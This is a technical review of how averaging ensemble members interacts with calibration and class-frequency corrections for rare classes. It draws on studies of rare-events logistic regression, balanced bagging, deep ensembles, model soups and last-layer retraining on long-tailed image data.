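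Adding members to an ensemble does not push the averaged probability above 0.5 if their log-odds are distributed symmetrically around a negative centre μ. For every member at μ + t there is another at μ − t, and their probabilities add up to less than 1, so the average stays below 0.5 however widely the members disagree. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, the average tends to about 0.35 as members are added. With a negative centre, the average can exceed 0.5 only if the distribution is asymmetric.

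### Why parameter uncertainty raises small probabilities

The average probability of 0.35 is higher than 0.27, the probability that corresponds to the average log-odds. Statisticians met this effect in rare-events data long before deep ensembles. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied outcomes such as wars. Each entry in their example data set is a pair of countries in a given year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries, or 0.34 per cent. Logistic regression models the probability of an event as π = 1/(1 + e^(−xβ)), where x holds the explanatory variables and β the coefficients. King and Zeng found that it underestimates the probability of rare events for two separate reasons.

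One is bias in the estimated coefficients. King and Zeng illustrate it with a single variable, many non-events and just five events. The upper end of the non-events is well known because there are so many of them. The lower end of the events is poorly known, and the lowest of five observations is usually above the true lower end. The best dividing line in the sample therefore lies too far towards the events. For a simple case, they approximate the resulting error in the constant term as

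(π̄ − 0.5) / ( n · π̄ · (1 − π̄) ),

where n is the number of observations and π̄ the average event probability. For rare events, this is about −1 divided by twice the number of events. With five events and 500 non-events, the error is −0.10, which makes the odds about 9 per cent too low.

The other reason applies even if the coefficients are unbiased. The usual method plugs the estimated β into the formula as if it were known exactly. King and Zeng instead average the probability over the posterior for β, the same integral that a Bayesian neural network would need. They show that the result is approximately

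π + (0.5 − π) · π · (1 − π) · v,

where v is the variance of the log-odds for the input in question. The correction comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which bends upwards below one half. Two points equally far to either side of a log-odds value therefore have an average probability above the one in the middle. Above one half the curve bends the other way, and averaging lowers the probability. Very small probabilities rise by a factor of about 1 + v/2. For networks A, B and C, v is 8/3 and the formula gives 0.39 against the exact 0.35. It overshoots because it is accurate only when the spread is small.

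King and Zeng simulated data with one explanatory variable and compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that applied both corrections. With 1,000 observations and 2.8 per cent events, the estimated probabilities differed by up to 2 percentage points, and the estimated relative risk between a high and a low value of the variable differed by 63 per cent. With 20,000 observations and 0.15 per cent events (about 30), the differences were still 1.8 percentage points in probability and 53.5 per cent in relative risk. In further simulations, the averaged probabilities had the lowest root mean square error of the three estimators.

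But the averaged probabilities were biased. Over repeated samples, the plug-in estimate with corrected coefficients is already too high by about the size of the correction term, so subtracting the term removes the bias. Averaging adds the term, which increases the bias but still gives a smaller typical error, because the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

These results come from models with a few coefficients and an approximately normal posterior. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, including neural networks, but did not test any.

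### Averaging before or after the frequency correction

A rise from 0.007 to 0.012 does not change the predicted class if the cut-off is one half. Correcting for an imbalance of 100 to 1 lowers the cut-off to 1/101, or 0.0099, and the prediction can then depend on whether averaging comes before or after the correction. Suppose the three networks give log-odds of −6.5, −5 and −3.5. Their probabilities are 0.0015, 0.0067 and 0.0293, which average 0.0125. Correcting this average gives the tail class a probability of 0.56, so the ensemble picks it. Correcting each network first and then averaging gives 0.43, so the ensemble picks the head class. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.40 in either order, because adding the same constant to every member shifts the average by that constant.

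Parameter uncertainty can therefore make an ensemble more likely to choose a rare class, but only if the ensemble averages raw probabilities and corrects for class frequency afterwards. The derivation of logit adjustment supports this order because it starts from p_train(y | x), and the averaged probability is the ensemble's estimate of it. The correction magnifies any error in the average, as it does with a single network's probabilities.

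### Bagging on balanced samples

Another way to combine the two steps is to build the correction into each member's training data. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers systematically underestimate the probability of the minority class on minority examples. Overall calibration can still look good because minority examples are a small part of the total.

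To improve probability estimates for rare classes, Wallace and Dahabreh use bagging: they draw many balanced random samples from the data, calibrate an estimator on each, and average the estimates. Keeping all the rare examples but only one in 100 common ones multiplies the odds of the rare class by 100, which adds log 100 to its log-odds. Averaging makes the estimates more stable than those from a single small balanced sample. Wallace and Dahabreh report that this drastically improved the estimates for minority examples without greatly affecting overall calibration. They also describe a Bayesian version that uses the spread of the bagged estimates to measure uncertainty.

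Collell, Prelec and Patil (2018), in *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, found the same pattern with decision trees and small neural networks. Their measure was the stratified Brier score, which for class k is

BSₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ (1 − p̂(k | xᵢ))², summed over the Nₖ examples whose true class is k.

Rebalanced ensembles scored better on the minority class, and ensembles trained on the original class frequencies scored better on the majority class.

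The score is computed separately for each true class, so it rewards high probabilities for that class whether or not they are justified. Suppose 1 per cent of examples are rare and the features carry no information. The calibrated probability of the rare class is then 0.01 for every example, which scores 0.98 on the rare class and almost zero on the common one, an average of 0.49. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, which is much better (lower) by this measure, but it overstates the probability of the rare class fiftyfold on data with the original frequencies. On a balanced test set, 0.5 would be calibrated.

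Medical statisticians, who care about the original frequencies, have come to the opposite conclusion about balancing. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), logistic regression on balanced data ranked patients no better than on the original data and strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome. The overestimation grew as the share of events fell. In the paper's ovarian tumour example, overestimating the risk of malignancy leads doctors to refer patients to specialised surgery too quickly. In simulations for *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025), Carriero, Luijken and colleagues found that uncorrected models were always calibrated at least as well as corrected ones, and that recalibrating could not always undo the overestimation.

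In principle, one can convert the probabilities back to the original class balance, because the sampling rate is known. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) shows that with random forests, the corrected estimate of the share of rare cases depends on settings such as the number of predictors and can be too high. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) examines the limits of another popular correction, fitting a logistic regression to the model's outputs. Balanced bagging is therefore a reasonable way to get probabilities for a balanced test set, but a poor one if the classes will be as unequal in use as they were in the original training data.

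Collell and colleagues prefer not to rebalance the training data. They draw ordinary random resamples, train a model on each, average the probabilities, and divide each class's average by its training frequency. They tested this method on 36 two-class data sets with decision trees, scoring it by the average of the two classes' recalls. With 100 trees, it beat a single tree with the same frequency correction on 31 data sets and lost on three. Against bagging on exactly balanced samples, it won on 27 and lost on nine. With neural networks, on 26 data sets, it beat a single corrected network every time but was roughly level with balanced bagging, with 13 wins and 12 losses.

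With few ensemble members, methods that balance the data did as well as the new method or better, but the new method gained substantially from 25 members upwards. Collell and colleagues explain that bagging removes variance but not bias, so bias makes up most of the error in a large ensemble, and they infer that their method has less bias. In these experiments, averaging and a frequency correction worked well together, but the models were small, and most image networks for long-tailed data do not use resampling.

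### Calibrated members can make an under-confident ensemble

Averaging calibrated networks can produce an under-confident ensemble. Suppose two bird species are equally common in the test data, and one network identifies them by the wing patch and another by the bill. Each clue indicates the right species 80 per cent of the time, and the two clues' errors are independent. Each network gives 0.8 to the species its clue indicates, so both are calibrated. When the networks agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time (0.64 out of 0.68), but their average is still 0.8. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct.

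Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. They define a score that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an over-confident one and negative for an under-confident one:

DC(p) = E[ (Y − p)² − p(1 − p) ],

where Y is 1 if the class is present and 0 if not. For an equally weighted average of K models,

DC(average) = average of the DC(pᵢ) − (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ E[ (pᵢ − pⱼ)² ].

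The last term is positive whenever any two models differ, so averaging them lowers the score, and the drop grows as they disagree more. For networks A, B and C, the photograph contributes a drop of 0.16.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows that an ensemble's confidence in its predicted class can never exceed the average confidence of its members. A calibrated model's confidence equals its accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than the average of its calibrated members must be under-confident. Forecasters who combine probability distributions face a similar problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that averaging the quantiles of several forecasts, instead of their probabilities, gives a more confident combined forecast but does not fully preserve calibration either.

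Lower confidence helps if the members are over-confident, as ordinary networks usually are, especially on tail classes. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 balanced CIFAR-10 images and found that over-confidence grew with a test image's distance from the training set. If a class has only five training images, new images of it will often be far from all five. Networks also tend to disagree more on such images, so averaging should lower confidence most where over-confidence is greatest.

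But the size of the reduction depends on how much the members disagree, and it need not match their over-confidence. If all the members confidently mistake a rare bird for the same common one, averaging does not lower the confidence. On head classes, where the members are closer to calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble under-confident.

The training recipe matters too. Mixup, a common technique, trains networks on blends of two images and their labels, which often makes the networks under-confident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on the full CIFAR data sets and tested two approximate Bayesian methods that average many versions of one network. SWAG samples parameters around a trained solution, and MC-dropout switches off random units at prediction time. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

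| Data set | Method | Average of 20 single models | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.17 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC-dropout | 6.55 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.34 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC-dropout | 4.92 | 9.05 |

Averaging made calibration worse every time. This matters for long-tailed training because some methods for it use mixup. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), for example, finds that mixup combined with logit adjustment improves both accuracy and calibration.

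Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first, then fitting a single temperature (a number that divides all the logits) on held-out data. On small balanced training sets, this could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble. Calibrating the members before averaging would make the ensemble under-confident again.

### Averaging logits or probabilities

Averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling. A single member that gives a class almost no probability can therefore make the ensemble's probability for that class very low. If two networks give the tail class log-odds of +1 and a third gives −9, averaging their probabilities gives 0.49, but averaging their log-odds gives a probability of only 0.09.

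The two methods can also pick different classes. If three members give the tail class log-odds of −3, +1 and +1, its average probability is just over 0.50, so probability averaging picks the tail class, as does a two-to-one majority vote. The average log-odds are −0.33, so logit averaging picks the head class. *StableTTA* (2026) describes such inconsistencies between voting, probability averaging and logit averaging, and notes that they are less likely when the members' logits are close together.

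*The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, 2023) compares logit averaging with probability averaging on balanced and long-tailed data. On balanced data, it found no significant difference in accuracy or in a ranking-based measure of calibration. On long-tailed data, logit averaging did better when the members had trained with a loss that reduces the bias from class imbalance. This may be because a class offset passes through a logit average unchanged but not through a probability average, as in the example above. The veto effect may also do less damage once the loss has raised the logits of rare classes. Because the advantage depends on the imbalance correction, it does not suggest that logit averaging helps rare classes by itself.

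Calibrating the members first gave the best accuracy in one study of other kinds of ensembles but not in another. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard model with one trained to be robust. Calibrating each model on ordinary validation data before combining them gave better accuracy on shifted test data than plain averaging or tuned weights. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines members that work from different types of input. On CREMA-D, an audio-visual emotion data set, logit averaging had the highest accuracy at every size from two to eight members, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then plain probability averaging.

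These ensembles mix different kinds of models, whose confidence levels may not be comparable, so calibrating each model before averaging keeps the most over-confident one from dominating. This is less of a problem in a standard deep ensemble, whose members share a design and a training recipe, so Rahaman and Thiery's advice to calibrate after averaging fits better there. Neither paper used long-tailed training data.

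### How much disagreement an ensemble needs

Theisen and colleagues measured the benefit of an ensemble by the share of the average member's errors that it removes, which they call the ensemble improvement rate, or EIR. They relate it to the disagreement-error ratio, or DER, which is the average churn between two members divided by their average error rate. For a competent ensemble on K classes, they prove

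DER ≥ EIR ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) · DER − (3K − 4)/K.

If two members disagree on 5 per cent of examples and each is wrong on 20 per cent, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.25, and a majority vote can remove at most a quarter of the errors. With 100 classes, the lower bound guarantees an improvement only if the ratio exceeds about 1.49. Members cannot disagree on more than 100 per cent of examples, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement when they are wrong more than 67 per cent of the time, as Yuan's networks were on the tail of CIFAR-100-LT.

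In experiments on images, text and tabular data, the improvement rate rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. The ratio was high for networks that did not fit all their training data and fell below 1 for those that fit it easily. With 25 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on small data sets, the ratio and the improvement were low on all seven tasks. Bayesian ensembles of 100 networks, sampled accurately from the posterior, had ratios above 1 and large improvements. Theisen and colleagues think this is because the posterior also covers networks that do not fit the data perfectly.

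This casts some doubt on the claim about rare classes, because Li and Zhang's argument is about networks that fit the scarce data equally well, and perfectly fitted networks gained least from averaging. A true posterior would not have this limitation. However, Theisen and colleagues did not study long-tailed data, and a few tail classes could behave differently from the average they measured.

If ensemble members disagree too little, training can push them to disagree more. Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles with loss terms that encourage or discourage differences between the members' predictions. Encouraging differences improved ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8, but made ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18 worse, because the members' average loss rose by more than the Jensen gap did. Discouraging differences did little harm to ensembles of large networks and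 sometimes improved them.

They attribute this to the confident, correct predictions that make up most of a large network's output. If three members all give the correct class 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. The members can differ noticeably only if some become less sure. If one drops to 0.79, the loss rises to 0.08. In another experiment, they built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures gave slightly better results than repeating a single architecture, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagreed less.

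The explanation is weaker for tail classes, where few predictions on new images are both confident and correct, so forced diversity might still help there. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, tested diversity on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. They trained models with three experts, whose logit adjustments had strengths 1 − λ, 1 and 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 2. A larger λ made the experts' predictions more diverse, but ensemble accuracy barely changed, and its correlation with three diversity measures was between −0.13 and 0.11. When they added a loss term to push the experts apart, greater diversity was associated with lower ensemble accuracy. They conclude that multi-expert models benefit more from lower variance than from higher diversity.

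That test used overall accuracy, so it would not show a gain on the tail classes that was offset by losses on the head classes. Both papers also concern differences in the networks' predictions. Abe and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that push networks apart in their parameters or internal features, so their results do not settle whether particles spread over a posterior would do better.

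## Independently trained ensembles compared with single models

An ensemble improves accuracy on a class only if its members make different mistakes on that class. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) measured how much ensembling helps the classes on which a single network performs worst. They used a standard deep ensemble of 20 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random changes (such as flips and crops) made to each image during training.

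The researchers tested six network designs on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. For each design, they ranked the classes by the accuracy of one network, the base model, and followed the ten best and ten worst classes as the ensemble grew. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 in per cent. The share of errors removed is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Data set and classes | One network | 20 networks | Errors removed | Churn |
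|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all | 73.6 | 78.2 | 17 | |
| CIFAR-100, ten best | 92.0 | 94.2 | 27 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ten worst | 49.7 | 59.1 | 19 | 39.9 |
| TinyImageNet, all | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14 | |
| TinyImageNet, ten best | 84.2 | 86.6 | 15 | 9.2 |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst | 16.6 | 24.8 | 10 | 33.2 |

Across all designs and both data sets, the worst classes gained between 5 and 13 points and the best classes between 1 and 4. The average over all classes stopped improving after four or five networks, but the worst classes were still improving at 20. In runs with up to 50 networks, the worst classes' gains slowly levelled off too.

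Ko and colleagues attribute the pattern to churn, the disagreement between two networks' predictions, which they averaged over 100 random pairs. Designs with more churn gained more accuracy from ensembling, with a correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. Ko and colleagues conclude that the failure on the worst classes is not systemic and that ensembling can overcome it, because the networks fail on different images of those classes.

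### How much of the gain would carry over to rare classes

The worst classes gained more accuracy points than the best classes, but mainly because they had more errors to remove. In nine of the twelve combinations of design and data set, the ensemble removed a larger share of the errors on the best classes than on the worst. Churn divided by the error rate, a ratio that Theisen and colleagues link to the benefit of an ensemble, is also lower on the worst classes, at 0.79 against 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.40 against 0.58 on TinyImageNet.

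On TinyImageNet, a large part of the failure looks systemic. Two ResNet-18s agree on about 67 per cent of the images from the worst classes, but each is right on only about 17 per cent, so both networks predict the same wrong class on roughly half of these images. Averaging cannot correct these shared errors, and the ensemble of 20 still misclassifies three quarters of these images.

Part of the gain is also a selection effect. Ko and colleagues picked the worst classes by the base model's score, then compared the ensemble with that same model. Some classes are in the bottom ten because that network happened to do badly on them, and almost any other network would do better.

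A rough calculation for CIFAR-100 gives the size of this selection bias. Two networks disagree on about 40 of the 100 test images of a hard class. If the images vary independently, the accuracy on that class has a standard deviation of at most 4.5 points between training runs. The accuracies of the 100 classes have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The lowest tenth of classes therefore have accuracies that are too low by chance, by up to (4.5² / 12) · 1.75, or about 3 points, on average, so perhaps 6 or more of the 9.4 points gained are a real effect of ensembling. The same bias makes the gain on the best classes look too small.

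More importantly, these classes may not be good stand-ins for rare ones. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are balanced, so every hard class has as many training images as an easy one. Five CIFAR-100 classes (boy, girl, lizard, otter and seal) are among the ten worst for the ensembles of all six designs, probably because they resemble other classes. Networks trained on 500 otter images may place the boundary between otters and seals differently from one training run to the next, whereas networks trained on only five may assign nearly all new otters to a common class whatever the random seed.

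One experiment, on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, does contain a rare group. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond people make up 15 per cent of the images, and 6 per cent of them are men, so blond men are about 0.9 per cent of the data. Ensembling twenty ResNet-18s raised overall accuracy from 92.0 to 94.0 per cent, and accuracy on blond men from 9.4 to 21.8 per cent.

The ensemble more than doubles the accuracy on blond men but still gets 78 per cent of them wrong. Blond men are a rare group within a class, not a rare class, and CelebA contains more than a thousand of them. On a small tabular data set about income, an ensemble of ten networks gave gains of 1.4 points (with an uncertainty of 3.1 points) for one small ethnic group and 0.04 points for another.

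Ko and colleagues measured only accuracy in these experiments, so their results do not show whether the ensemble's confidence on the worst classes was any more reliable.

### Which kind of randomness makes the members differ

To find out why the same training recipe gives different networks, Ko and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time and fixed the others. They compared the networks' accuracy curves over training, using the average gap between curves and the variance at each epoch.

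Changing only the order of the training images produced as much variation as changing everything. With the order fixed, new initial weights or new random augmentations made little difference. For most architectures, ensembles whose members differed only in image order also had the smallest accuracy gap between the best and worst classes, including when compared with ensembles that varied everything. ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet was an exception, since varying the augmentations narrowed its gap the most.

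Fort and colleagues found that initial weights matter more than image order. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain why their result differs from that of Ko and colleagues, who trained with large steps. Fort and colleagues noted that with large steps, image order adds more randomness than the initial weights do. Ko and colleagues' measure is also indirect, because two networks can have the same accuracy at every epoch and still fail on different images.

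Image order could matter even more in long-tailed training, because a class with five images appears in at most five batches per epoch. Nobody in this line of work has tested this on classes that small.

### Everyone gains, but the gap can widen

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) came to a more mixed conclusion about ensembles and disadvantaged groups in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained 1,000 networks in ensembles of ten on binary tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is at least 40. They compared results by gender, age and race on two face datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, and on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset.

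Ensembling improved overall performance on every task, raising accuracy on the face tasks by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every comparison, but the gap between the groups sometimes grew. Single FairFace networks predicting age had a true positive rate (the share of actual positives they find) 15.3 points higher for men than for women. Ensembling widened this gap by 1.7 points, because the rate rose for men but stayed flat for women. In other comparisons the gap shrank or hardly changed. When the networks predicted gender, for example, the gap between age groups narrowed by 0.7 points.

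Disagreement among members is again the explanation. Schweighofer and colleagues measured this disagreement for each group with the Jensen gap, the amount by which averaging the members' predictions lowers the log loss. Ensembling helped groups unequally when their Jensen gaps differed and about equally when the gaps were similar.

The experimenters then produced the effect on purpose. They trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts, and each input was two pictures joined together. For one group, the two pictures were identical. For the other, they showed different garments of the same type, so one network could rely on the first picture and another on the second. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4 to 92.4 per cent and widened the gap in true positive rate between the groups from 8.0 to 13.3 points. In a follow-up, the less favoured group had random noise as its second picture,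 and the experimenters blended noise into the other group's second picture. When the second picture was pure noise for both groups, ensembling raised accuracy by only 0.5 points and no longer widened the gap.

This fits the CelebA result, where blond men gained more than other people because the networks disagreed about them, not because they were rare. Likewise, averaging helps a tail species if the networks recognise it by different clues, but if they all mistake it for the same common species, the head classes gain more.

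The two papers also define groups differently. Ko and colleagues mostly looked at groups with low accuracy, which have plenty of room to improve. Schweighofer and colleagues defined groups by age, gender or race, and the group that initially performs worse need not be the one whose predictions vary most.

Unlike *FAIR-Ensemble*, the later paper also reports calibration. Ensembles had a lower ECE than their members on every task and for every protected group, though some groups remained worse calibrated than others. As a result, the choice of cut-off mattered more. Single networks had about the same accuracy at any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the ensembles had a clear best value for each group. On the FairFace gender task, choosing a separate cut-off for each age group reduced the difference in positive predictions between the groups from 14.2 to 5.5 points, while accuracy fell only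 from 91.3 to 91.1 per cent.

That is encouraging for rare classes, because correcting for class frequencies also amounts to shifting the decision threshold. But these are binary classification tasks with thousands of images per group, and ECE mostly reflects large classes. More direct tests use ensembles of three networks trained with re-balanced losses on long-tailed data.

### One larger network

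An ensemble uses many times the computation of one of its members, so comparing the two favours the ensemble. A larger single network might perform as well with the same computation. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network of the same depth. The two had the same Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set.

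The ensemble and the wide network also tended to help on the same images. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81, about as high as between two equally good ensembles. So images on which the ensemble's members disagree tend to be those on which a larger network would do better.

Abe and colleagues also tested the idea that disagreement carries extra information about uncertainty. They define the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which gives the identity

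ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + variance between the members.

For instance, if one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.42. The 0.08 difference is the variance between the two networks' predictions, summed over both classes.

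As expected, the ensemble's predictions had more variance on images from a different source than the training data, but only because the individual networks were less sure. At a given level of average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar images. Exact Bayesian inference, which could be computed for simpler models, did give extra variance on unfamiliar inputs. The paper concludes that ensemble members "should not be interpreted as true posterior samples".

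This weakens the Bayesian explanation of why ensembles might help rare classes. New images of a species with five training photographs are often unfamiliar in this sense, and models drawn from the true posterior should disagree more on them. If a deep ensemble's members disagree no more than their own confidence already implies, the ensemble misses part of what the posterior would add. Li and Zhang's argument is about the posterior, so this finding does not refute it, but it means a plain ensemble may be a poor test of it.

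Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles are no better calibrated on shifted data than single networks that are equally well calibrated on ordinary data. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a given network, because training one large network to match an ensemble can be difficult.

Their data were balanced and they did not report results by class. *FAIR-Ensemble* partly fills that gap by reporting accuracy on the worst classes. On TinyImageNet, a single VGG16, an older design with many parameters, matched an ensemble of 20 ResNet-50s on average accuracy (60.4 per cent for both). On each model's own ten worst classes, the VGG16 scored 26.2 per cent and the ensemble 28.1. Changing the design therefore gave nearly the same benefit as combining 20 networks.

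On CIFAR-100, a bigger network did not help the worst classes. Going from ResNet-9 to ResNet-50 raised average accuracy from 72.2 to 74.9 per cent, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 51.3 to 50.7 per cent. An ensemble of twenty ResNet-9s reached 58.4 per cent on those classes. So a larger single network can replace an ensemble on only some problems, even when no class is rare.

### Pretrained encoders and averaged weights

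Starting with a network that has already learned from other data gives much larger gains. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on a very large and varied collection of images with text, to long-tailed data. The encoder is the part that turns an image into features. Even with the encoder frozen and only a last layer trained, accuracy on the few-shot classes of CIFAR-100-LT (imbalance ratio 100) was 60.4 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for the small networks that Yuan trained from scratch.

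CLIP was almost certainly pretrained on far more than five images of otters, so these classes are rare only in the labelled data. The advantage shrinks when the pretraining data do not cover the task. On NIH-CXR-LT, a chest X-ray dataset, the same frozen encoder reached 16.7 per cent on the few-shot classes.

When networks share a starting point, one can average their weights instead of their predictions to get a single network, called a model soup. This would be unlikely to work for networks from separate random starting points, since Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of such networks are almost perpendicular. In a plain soup, the networks all train on the full long-tailed data, here with logit adjustment, but with different seeds and settings.

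LT-Soups gives its networks different data. It draws subsets of the training images with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, fine-tunes one or more networks on each, and merges them in order of increasing imbalance:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · weights of the next network + λ · weights merged so far.

The sequence starts from the original CLIP weights. With λ = 0.7 and eight subsets, the network from the most imbalanced subset makes up 0.30 of the final weights, and the original CLIP weights make up about 0.06. The method then retrains the last layer on all the data.

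The table compares few-shot accuracy, in per cent. The "light" column shows a single network that trains only a small set of added parameters (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), and the "full" column shows a single network that trains all parameters.

| Data set | One network, full | One network, light | Plain soup | LT-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 69.3 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.9 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
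| Places-LT | 41.4 | 50.5 | 43.7 | 50.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| NIH-CXR-LT | 20.0 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 30.9 |

Plain soups scored 0 to 3.7 points higher than a single fully fine-tuned network. A single lightly tuned network scored 5.5 to 9.1 points higher than the fully fine-tuned one, and did better than LT-Soups on three of the five data sets. Light tuning keeps the network close to features that already describe rare classes well, whereas full fine-tuning can overwrite those features to fit five images or the head classes.

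LT-Soups has a clearer advantage on head classes and overall. On iNaturalist, it scored 76.7 per cent on many-shot classes, against 72.4 for light tuning. These results come from one random seed, so differences of under a point mean little.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested model soups on a long-tailed TinyImageNet, averaging the weights of 16 networks for each soup and counting every class with up to 100 images as tail. One fully fine-tuned network scored 67.7 per cent on the tail. A soup of networks trained on all the data scored 73.0, a soup from subsets with an imbalance ratio of 8 scored 75.0, and LT-Soups scored 75.2. Averaging therefore accounts for most of the gain, and changing the class balance adds about two points.

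Removing too many head-class images hurt performance. A soup of models trained on fully balanced subsets scored only 70.1 on the tail classes and almost nine points lower on the head classes than a single fully fine-tuned network.

This experiment is more relevant to rare classes than the balanced ones, because its tail classes are small. The plain soup raised accuracy by 5.3 points on the tail and 2.5 on the head, removing about 15 per cent of the errors on both. But a soup is one network, and some of its benefit may come from staying nearer to the CLIP weights, which an ensemble of separate networks would not do.

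### Retraining only the last layer

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested a change to a single network that needs much less compute. They trained a network from scratch with balanced softmax, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. Few-shot accuracy rose for every seed on every data set they tried. The table gives averages over three seeds, in per cent, before and after retraining.

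| Data set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 61.9 → 57.2 | 40.4 → 41.0 | 19.9 → 25.1 | 40.7 → 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6 → 54.5 | 51.4 → 48.5 | 38.2 → 45.1 | 51.0 → 49.4 |
| Places-LT | 36.8 → 26.2 | 27.5 → 30.5 | 18.6 → 28.4 | 27.6 → 28.4 |

Terven and colleagues infer that part of the remaining tail error after balanced softmax is in the last layer, which has learned mostly from head images. But the second stage also corrects for class frequency twice. It draws the classes equally often, yet keeps the term log πₖ inside the softmax, where πₖ is the share of class k in the original data. A layer that minimised this loss perfectly would have

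softmax(zₖ + log πₖ) ∝ p(x | k), so zₖ = log p(x | k) − log πₖ + a constant.

The balanced prediction depends only on log p(x | k). The extra −log πₖ adds another 4.6 to the log-odds in favour of a class that is 100 times rarer. In practice the retraining is short and starts from the old layer, so it probably stops well before the full 4.6 shift develops.

The results look like the effect of such a push. Tail accuracy rises, head accuracy falls, and the average barely changes, much as happened when Zhu and colleagues strengthened the logit adjustment. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues retrained the last layer of other fine-tuned CLIP models with logit adjustment, tail accuracy went from 73.9 to 73.8 per cent for a lightly tuned network and from 73.0 to 73.4 per cent for a plain soup.

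If the over-correction is real, it should also make the network over-confident about rare classes on a balanced test set. Terven and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they recommend studying it separately for each group of classes.

The starting network was also weak. Terven and colleagues list published results for comparison, including another balanced softmax network that reached 50.8 per cent overall on CIFAR-100-LT and 33.4 per cent on few-shot classes, well above their retrained network. Training recipes differ between papers, but here too the recipe can matter more than the second stage.

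### Training and prediction costs

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for both training and prediction. The table lists this compute alongside the gains on weak classes. Each gain is relative to one ordinary network from the same experiment, so the rows show the rough size of the gains and not a ranking.

| Approach | Training | Networks run per image | Weak classes | Strong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
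| 20 ResNet-18s, balanced CIFAR-100 | 20 full runs | 20 | +9.4 | +2.2 |
| Plain soup, TinyImageNet-LT | 16 full fine-tuning runs | 1 | +5.3 | +2.5 |
| LT-Soups, TinyImageNet-LT | 16 runs, mostly on part of the data, and a last layer | 1 | +7.5 | +1.6 |
| Light fine-tuning, TinyImageNet-LT | 1 run | 1 | +6.2 | −0.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, CIFAR-100-LT | 1 run and a few minutes | 1 | +5.2 | −4.7 |

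On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, last-layer retraining added 7 to 9 per cent to the training time. With enough hardware, the runs for a soup or an ensemble can go in parallel and need not take longer than a single run, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Someone who wants better accuracy on rare classes from a fixed budget would therefore start with a pretrained encoder and light fine-tuning, and add a frequency correction before training more networks.

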